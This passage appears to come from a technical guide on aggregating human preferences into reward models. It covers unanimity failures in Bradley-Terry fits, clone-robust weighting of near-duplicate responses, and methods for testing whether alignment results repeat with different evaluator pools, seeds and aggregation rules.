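All five evaluators prefer the reworded C to the original, three of them because it is more detailed and two because it is less critical of eating meat. The Bradley-Terry fit gives criticism a weight of about 0.19 and detail about 0.13, so the reworded version scores lower. (The published proof uses a wrong value for one group's weights, which, as Nasipuri and colleagues note, can be corrected. The weights here are corrected ones.)

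The evaluators split three to two on the other five pairs, and these pairs largely determine the weights. To get the unanimous pair right, the model would need to weight detail more than twice as heavily as criticism, which would make the five disputed pairs fit worse. The fit on the unanimous pair would barely improve, because two nearly identical responses must have nearly identical scores whatever the weights. If each response could have its own score, the model could raise the reworded C's score without changing any others. As Halpern and colleagues describe, the fit generally follows directions in which many comparisons point or responses differ a lot, and a unanimous preference can lie in a direction where neither is true.

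A gap of 0.001 hardly matters in itself, and the fit would have ranked the pair correctly if the rewording had changed both features ten times as much. The danger is with responses that nobody judged. Suppose a new response D has −1 for criticism and 0.5 for detail, so that it differs from C in the same way as the reworded version, but by a hundred times as much. All five evaluators would prefer D to C, but the fitted weights score it 0.12 lower. If the starting model was equally likely to give either and β is 0.1, the trained model gives C about 3.4 times as often as D.

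### Copeland's rule with unanimous pairs protected

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes the fitted reward model follow the majority ranking whenever a linear model can produce that ranking. But it also proves that no linear rule that uses only the winner of each vote can guarantee unanimity. When the model can't follow all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one of them, and without the margins there is no way to identify which ones are unanimous.

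The paper's remedy therefore keeps a separate list of unanimous pairs. It works as follows:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority, as in Copeland's rule.
2. Rule out every ranking that reverses a unanimous pair or that no set of weights can produce.
3. Put in first place the response with the most wins that can still come first in one of the remaining rankings.
4. Fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

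In the four-response example, this gives A, B, the reworded C and then C, which is also the majority ranking. The rule always respects unanimity, and it follows the majority ranking if the model can produce that ranking. A response that a majority ranks first always comes first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. Each step is a standard linear program, so the computation is manageable.

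The method requires the majority's choice on every pair and a record of which pairs are unanimous, but most datasets have only one label per pair. It can also fail to return an answer, because there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous pairs if evaluators' rankings don't come from weighted sums of the features. Finally, it determines only the order of the responses. Many sets of weights produce the same order with different gaps between the responses' scores, and the last training step depends on those gaps.

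Like Copeland's rule, the method lacks reinforcement for full rankings. Kemeny's rule keeps that property if one picks the best ranking that a linear model can produce, but then it loses unanimity. Requiring the ranking to respect unanimous pairs restores unanimity but breaks reinforcement. So a developer who chose Kemeny so that rounds of feedback would combine consistently can't assume that the trained model will have that property.

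### More flexible models and better-spread comparisons

Real reward models are not usually linear in a few features, but making the model more flexible does not by itself guarantee unanimity. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that unanimity can still fail with only three evaluators and two features. This holds when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on its parameters.

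Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs place enough responses to use up the model's flexibility, then move one of them slightly in a direction that everyone likes. For polynomials of degree d, this takes d(d + 1) + 2 responses: four for a linear model, eight for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. For a network with two hidden units, the construction uses 27. A more flexible model can therefore handle any short list of responses, but a longer list can make it fail. They conjecture that the same holds for deep networks and transformers of fixed size, at least with a frozen representation. They chose the responses' positions to cause a failure, so the proofs don't show how often failures occur in ordinary data.

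They also explain how the model can get a small difference between responses wrong even when nobody disagrees about it. Suppose there is only one evaluator, but the developer limits the overall size of the weights. Giving more weight to one feature then leaves less for the others, and the model puts most of the weight on common or large differences, so it can misjudge a small one. When evaluators do disagree, their conflicting choices penalise large gaps in score, which restricts the weights in a similar way even if the developer sets no limit.

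This suggests changing the comparisons instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity, even for responses outside the data, if the differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly over all directions. Then an evaluator's share of the loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the evaluator's own weights. If the fitted weights went against a direction that every evaluator likes, turning them towards that direction would reduce their angle to every evaluator's weights, so they could not have been the best fit. The proof assumes that evaluators rank responses by weighted sums and that at least two evaluators have different priorities.

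Unanimity can still fail if the differences cover all directions evenly but are larger in some directions than in others. A developer can equalise the sizes by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder because a language model's responses tend to vary in a few typical ways. The developer may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy don't calculate how many comparisons a developer would need.

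Even with ideal data, the fitted reward model may not follow the majority. Following the majority may also be undesirable, because a tiny shift between two nearly equal groups would then replace one group's weights with the other's. A blend of the two sets of weights would be more stable from one pool of evaluators to the next.

Dozens of evaluators rarely all agree on contested questions, which limits how often these results apply in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy think the results matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that scores it lower is hard to defend.

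### What it costs to impose the conditions

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a linear model must bend to satisfy the conditions. They add a separate correction, which they call slack, to each response's score:

score = weighted sum of features + slack

In the example with one feature, where B could never come first, a weight of 1 gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2. Adding slack of 1.001 to B's score puts it ahead of C. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair and every majority preference in the right order by at least a chosen margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous pair. Unlike the Copeland-based method, it always returns an answer.

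For m responses, the total slack needed is at most the margin times m²/4, and some cases need at least half of that. The total depends on the margin, so a small total does not by itself mean that the linear model nearly fits. A positive total also doesn't prove that a linear model can't satisfy the conditions, because the chosen margin may be too large for it.

The slack exists only for responses in the data, so the developer has to score new responses with the weighted sum alone. The weights that need the least slack may not be the best ones for this. In one of the paper's examples, with four responses and one evaluator, the weight that minimises slack gets four of the six pairs wrong once the slack is removed. Another weight needs about 60% more slack but gets only two wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which adds a penalty for each comparison the weighted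 sum gets wrong.

They tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground between people. In this data, groups of five ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features. The table gives the share of pairs that the weighted sum alone ranked the wrong way.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
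| Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack plus a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The ordinary fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs, which suggests that the problem occurs outside constructed examples, though not often. The large gap on the other pairs is less surprising, since the new methods aim to follow majorities and the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't. The researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the results don't show which method ranks new responses best. A method that follows every three-to-two vote this closely may also be fitting preferences that depend on who happened to be in each group.

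### Reworded copies

Near-duplicates in the list of responses cause a different problem. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%, although nobody's preference between the two restaurants has changed.

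This example uses plurality. The Borda count would still pick one of the Chinese floors, since each beats the Indian restaurant by 52 to 48. But copies can distort the Borda result in another way, which matters because ordinary reward training tends towards the Borda order. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) describe a population in which A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The table shows each option's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself or an exact copy as half a win.

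| Responses on the list | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 53% | 50% | 47% | A |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 51% | 54% | 48% | B |

The copy is another opponent that B usually beats and A usually loses to. Language models produce many such copies because they tend to give the same few answers in many wordings.

A developer can merge exact copies of a response before training, but most clones are only similar. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define robustness to approximate clones. Suppose someone adds a response very close to an existing one, and the data match the population's preferences both before and after. A robust method gives the two responses nearly the same score and barely changes the earlier scores. More precisely, for any tolerated change δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no earlier score by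 more than δ. The standard way of fitting a reward model does not meet this condition, which is stronger than the usual requirement in voting theory that only the winner stay the same.

Their remedy gives each response a uniqueness weight, w. Imagine all possible responses as points in a space, and assign each point to the nearest response in the data. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it. The loss then becomes

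loss = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

where the first sum covers all pairs and λ sets a small penalty on large scores. The resulting scores follow a weighted Borda order in which each opponent counts according to its uniqueness, not how often it was sampled. If A, B and C start with a third of the weight each, an exact copy of C takes half of C's third, and A stays in first place.

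Near copies don't always split their weight so evenly. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a new response close to the third cuts the third's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. Together the two hold 0.42, up from the third's original 0.375, and this increase approaches zero as they get closer. The proof that the method is robust assumes that people's preferences change only gradually across the space.

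Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of evaluator with different tastes. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard loss, romance scored highest in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same across the two datasets. The simulated evaluators had the same preference pattern as the A, B and C population, so the experiment confirms that the effect also occurs in a neural network trained on text. It doesn't show how common the effect is, which the researchers leave as an open question.

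### Deciding which responses are alike

With the weighted loss, the scores no longer depend much on how often the language model repeats itself, but they do depend on how the developer measures distance between responses and where the space of possible responses ends. In the Paris experiment, the distances came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and the space was a cube around its values. Other choices of space gave similar results there. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when responses count as close.

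Measuring the distance between responses is hardest on the prompts where it matters most. "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat isn't wrong" share nearly all their words, and a distance measure that focuses on topic may place them close together. The method would then treat opposite answers as copies and make them share their weight, and the assumption that preferences change gradually would fail. A bizarre answer that resembles nothing else has the reverse problem. It can be assigned a large region of the space, so how A and B each do against it could decide which of them wins.

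Other researchers have looked for better ways to set the weights. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes that the weighting should be symmetric and continuous, and that similar items should share their weight. Sharing weight is easiest when items are either copies or not, but similarity is a matter of degree. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) handles this by applying a range of cut-offs to the distance and building the final weights from the results. Both approaches still require choosing a measure of distance.

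Copies can still affect the reward model even if the developer applies a clone-proof voting rule, such as ranked pairs, before training. The rule protects the collective ranking from copies, but the developer then usually splits that ranking into pairs for the logistic loss. Every extra copy of C adds more pairs involving C, and these affect the shared parameters.

### Two checks on a trained reward model

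A developer can test whether the reward model reverses unanimous preferences by taking pairs that several people have judged, finding those on which everyone agreed, and counting how many the model scores the wrong way. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous and the count measures only ordinary accuracy. Even ten matching votes don't prove that the whole population agrees, since ten people chosen at random from a population split 80–20 will all side with the majority about 11% of the time. But a reversed ten-to-nil vote still needs an explanation. If the model reverses none of 300 such pairs, the true reversal rate is probably below 1%.

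Some of these pairs should be new responses from the trained language model, because a small error in the data can become a large one further from the data, as it did with response D. If there are reversals, the developer can check whether they persist with a more flexible model or after equalising the sizes of the differences.

To test how the reward model handles clones, the developer adds paraphrases of existing responses and retrains it. Evaluators should compare each paraphrase with the same responses that its original was compared with, so that their choices reflect any real effect of the wording. Because only gaps between scores matter, the developer should subtract the average score of the original responses from each model's scores before comparing them. The developer then checks whether each paraphrase scores about the same as its original and how far the scores of the other responses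 moved. Retraining on unchanged data with a different random seed shows how much scores move without the paraphrases.

Paraphrasing each response in turn can reveal a problem that paraphrasing only the leading answer would miss. In the population above, copying A or B leaves A in first place, and only a copy of C makes B the winner.

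## Testing the result by repeating the process

Adding paraphrases or changing the random seed tests a reward model while the evaluators stay the same. To find out how much the result depends on who the evaluators are, a developer has to recruit different ones and measure how the trained model changes. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun, with a new pool of evaluators, new judgements, a new reward model and a newly trained language model. But researchers have repeated most of these steps separately, and their experiments show how to design a full rerun.

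### The steps of a repeat run

1. Before collecting any judgements, write down what counts as the same result and how large a difference is acceptable.
2. Recruit a second pool in the same way as the first or, if that costs too much, split or resample the existing pool by person.
3. Combine each pool's judgements by the same rule and fit a separate reward model to each.
4. Train a language model with each reward model, or have each reward model re-rank the same set of responses.
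5. Compare the results, and check the difference against the one between two runs that used the same pool.

The first step is to choose a measure of agreement before collecting the data, because a developer who chooses one afterwards can nearly always find one on which the runs agree. The right measure depends on the claim. A claim that most people prefer response B requires B to win in both runs, while a claim that people are deeply divided requires similar percentages in both.

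The second step treats the person, not the label, as the unit. If Ana gave 1,000 labels and the developer divides the labels at random, about 500 of hers land in each half, and the two reward models agree partly because both have learned her taste. The same applies to resampling, which means drawing a new pool from the old one with replacement. Pandita and colleagues describe procedures for different datasets. If everyone judged everything, the developer redraws the list of people and the list of prompts. If fixed groups judged separate batches, the developer redraws the batches and then the people within each. A simpler method redraws people separately for every prompt, but it discards the record of who judged what. Pandita and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which 123 people had all judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference between two models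 (the chance of so large a difference if they were equally good) was 0.019 instead of 0.045.

Splitting a pool and resampling it are imperfect substitutes for recruiting new evaluators. Each half of a split pool is half the size, so two halves differ more than two full pools would. Resampling keeps the size but treats the pool as the population, so it tends to reproduce the first result. Suppose 22 of 40 evaluators prefer B to A. In resamples of 40, B wins about 68% of the time, A wins 21% and the rest are ties. If the population is evenly divided, a new pool would favour A as often as B. Neither method can detect a skewed recruitment channel, because everyone in the data came through it.

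Re-ranking approximates the fourth step with less computation. The developer samples, say, 16 responses to each prompt once, then finds the one each reward model scores highest. This leaves out the last training step, which can magnify small gaps in score, so agreement here doesn't guarantee that the trained models will agree. A developer can recount votes thousands of times and refit a reward model dozens of times, but can usually retrain the language model only a few times. Even if ten independent pairs of runs all agree, the true repeatability could still be as low as about 74%.

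### Changing one thing at a time

Two runs with different evaluators often also differ in their sampled responses and random seeds. The developer can find out which of these differences affects the result by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The judgements and everything else | Chance in training |
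| Evaluators | Prompts, responses, instructions and rule | Who was in the pool |
| Sampled responses | Evaluators, instructions and rule | The starting model or the sampling settings |
| Instructions, assigned at random within one pool | Prompts, responses and rule | How people read the task |
| Aggregation rule | The judgements | The choice of rule |

The first thing to vary is the random seed, because this shows how much two runs differ when nothing else has changed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. On a summarising task, the largest versions predicted about 71% of human choices, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each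 picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of the 16 were probably about equally good, so a different choice may not matter to users. But if two pools of evaluators led to different choices on half the prompts, a developer couldn't yet tell whether the pools were the cause. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models disagreed more as RLHF moved the language model away from its starting point.

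The last training step adds its own variation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, using the average score of ten reward models. A larger reward model scored 29% of the copies below the model they started from. Banerjee and colleagues then penalised changes more heavily where the ten reward models disagreed. This cut the share to 5%, with no significant change in the average score.

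With several pools and several seeds for each, a developer can subtract the effect of the seeds. If s is the number of models trained per pool, then

variance due to pools = variance of the pool averages − (variance between seeds) / s

Suppose the developer trains three models for each of five pools, each with a different seed, and records how often each model gives response B. If the standard deviation is 6 points between pool averages and 3 points between seeds, the pools account for √(36 − 9/3), or about 5.7 points. If the standard deviation between pool averages were 2 points instead, the pools would account for 1 point. These estimates are rough because there are only five pools.

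*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, then retrained seven language models while changing one factor at a time. Another AI model scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness.

| What changed | Comparison | Gap in average score |
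|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 (toxicity) |
| Evaluators | White or Black participants' ratings | 0.046 (emotional awareness) |
| Evaluators | Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | 0.049 (emotional awareness) |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 (toxicity) |
| Handling of disagreement | Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 (toxicity) |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 (toxicity) |

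In this experiment, two of the technical choices mattered more than which group supplied the ratings. But the groups differed by design, so the gaps between them don't show how far two random pools would diverge. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A developer who changes one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. For example, adding a reworded copy of response C may change the winner under Borda but not under ranked pairs, so a developer who tests copies under only one rule learns little about the other.

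### Measures for prompts, rankings and models

For a single prompt, the developer can compare how often each model gives each answer. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, compare budgets with a measure that also works for answers:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences in percentage points

A score of 100 means identical percentages, and 0 means the models have no answers in common. For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

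Suppose three training runs produce models that answer the meat prompt in these proportions:

| Run | A: it is wrong | B: balanced | C: it isn't wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| First pool, new seed | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Second pool | 30% | 45% | 25% |

B is the most common answer in every run. The similarity is 96 between the two runs with the first pool, but only 75 between the first run and the one with the second pool, so at least a quarter of users would get a different answer if the developer had hired the second pool. The order also changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, which gives a τ of 0.33. The developer can say that B came first with both pools, but not that A is a marginal view. One new seed gives little evidence of how much results vary with the same pool, so the developer should also train a few more models before attributing the whole gap to the evaluators.

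For a whole model, the developer repeats this over many prompts and reports the similarity on the worst tenth of them as well as the average. If the similarity is 98 on 90 prompts and 70 on the other ten, the average is 95.2, which looks reassuring even if those ten are all the moral questions in the test. Direct contests between the two models can be just as misleading, because each model may win half of them even if the two give opposite answers to every prompt.

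Kraus and Kroll recommend measuring agreement between individual evaluators with Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different items. But training often uses labels that combine several people's judgements, and *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that the reliability of the combined label is then the right thing to measure. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, if one person's rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of 0.81.

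Developers can also check how few votes they would need to remove to change a ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing two Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. Removing so few votes at random would rarely have as large an effect, because the method targets the most influential ones. Developers can use it to find near-ties in minutes on a laptop.

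Removing evaluators at random is a milder test. In *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for video-generation models, dropping 30% of the evaluators typically moved a model's score by 0.033, while cutting the pool to 20 people moved it by 0.204.

### Two pools, one leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks models by their average results, so it can stay the same while many of the judgements behind it change. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Jha also studied MT-Bench, where one pool of judges consisted of the benchmark's creators and the other of recruited experts.

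| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,885 | 246 |
| The pools give different verdicts, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| The pools name opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that change place on the leaderboard | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Comparisons on which people agree are probably the easier ones. Across all of MultiPref, the share of comparisons with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking ties, which is a strong reason to choose that rule in advance.

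The reversals don't show up on the leaderboard because they cancel out. If a change of pool turns 46 of a model's 1,000 comparisons from losses into wins and another 46 from wins into losses, its average doesn't move, even though 92 labels are reversed. A reward model learns from the individual labels, but it also averages over similar prompts, so scattered reversals may partly cancel. If the reversals all point the same way, for example because experts prefer more caution than crowdworkers on medical questions, the reward model learns them. Jha proposes that reward models inherit the disagreement but did not train any to test this.

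Jha tested AI judges, which developers often use to compare trained models. All three language models agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. They also changed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases when the two responses swapped places. A developer who uses an AI judge to compare two runs should therefore show it every pair in both orders.

The identical leaderboards were partly luck. Switching pools typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 points, so two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places. Jha then estimated what would happen with more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The third column shows the chance those figures imply for a single pair of neighbouring models.

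| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

Jha supports these estimates by resampling the comparisons on the real six-model leaderboard, which also gives 28%. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the real gaps are uneven and the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. By the same reasoning, the chance of a swap somewhere on the leaderboard must be higher than that. The percentages are therefore rough, but adding models to the same range clearly leaves smaller gaps and makes swaps more likely. The study also compares crowdworkers with experts, and two pools of crowdworkers might agree more closely.

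*STABLEVAL* (2026) proposes a way to make such rankings more stable when the pool changes. It replaces the majority label on each item with partial credit, based on an estimate of how reliable each evaluator is. If the statistical model is right, the effect of dropping evaluators at random disappears as the number of items grows. But the method treats disagreement as error about a true label, so it suits factual questions better than the meat prompt.

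### Repeated labelling and public input

Researchers have rerun the labelling step on its own. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) covers nine published annotation tasks that were repeated, sometimes at least three months apart and sometimes with evaluators from different places. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) measures agreement between repetitions, using 3.9 million labels of facial expressions from pools in Budapest, Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City. Neither project trained a model on each repetition and compared the models' behaviour.

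Public-input processes ask a sample of the public to write or choose principles for an AI model. The best-known example is a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups and gave each statement a score:

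score = (share of the first group who agree) × (share of the second group who agree)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and is excluded, but 81% in the second group would be enough to include it. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements left after moderation, each statement received about 140 votes, and a score near the cut-off would have a typical random error of about 0.06. A second sample of the public would therefore probably have moved some statements across the cut-off.

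The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second public sample would have led to a different model. A rerun could also vary the 21 example statements that participants saw first, the moderation, the cut-off and the manual merging of similar statements. The researchers published the votes, so anyone could split the participants at random and see how many principles are selected in both halves.

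*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which the first public session gathered views on how AI assistants should handle questions about wars and conflicts, and a later one collected feedback on a draft policy. Because these sessions were stages of one process, they don't show whether another group would have produced the same draft.

Anthis and colleagues simulated deliberation, which made it practical to repeat thousands of times. AI agents interviewed simulated people, then represented them in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget between four priorities. A person's preferred budget had more influence on the outcome if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Speaking order is as arbitrary as a random seed, so two discussions between agents representing the same people could end with different budgets.

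The study also included 746 real participants, but each deliberated, in person or through an agent, alongside simulated people, so no all-human group made a decision that a second group could try to reproduce. In the two processes that involved a group discussion, participants changed their own preferred budgets by about 14 to 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the exercise with the same people would not be a fresh run, because they would start from different views.

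### What to do when runs disagree

The developer should first find out which step causes the disagreement. If new seeds alone produce it, hiring more evaluators won't help much, but averaging several reward models might. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such averages were more robust than single models, especially when the models were pretrained with different seeds, but averaging did not remove errors that all the models shared. If two pools disagree by a wide margin, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should check whether recruitment or instructions changed between runs.

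If the pools disagree by chance, the simplest response is to combine them and ask more people. The developer should set the final number in advance, because stopping as soon as a favoured answer takes the lead would bias the result. Asking more people makes sense when the lead is moderate, but less so when it is small. If 204 people in a combined pool of 400 prefer B to A, B's support is 51%, give or take about five points, and it might take thousands more people to establish which answer has the majority.

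Reporting a near-tie with the percentages is then more honest than publishing a winner. The model still has to respond, and if both answers are acceptable, it can give each in proportion to its support across many responses, or present both with a note that people are divided. If the choice affects only the user, as with tone or length, the developer can let the user decide.

If a representative panel made the decision and a second panel disagrees, the developer can keep the first decision and publish the second alongside it. It can also set a rule in advance that both panels must approve any change. On a factual question, such as the dose of a medicine, the developer should consult a pharmacist or a reliable reference instead of holding a third vote.
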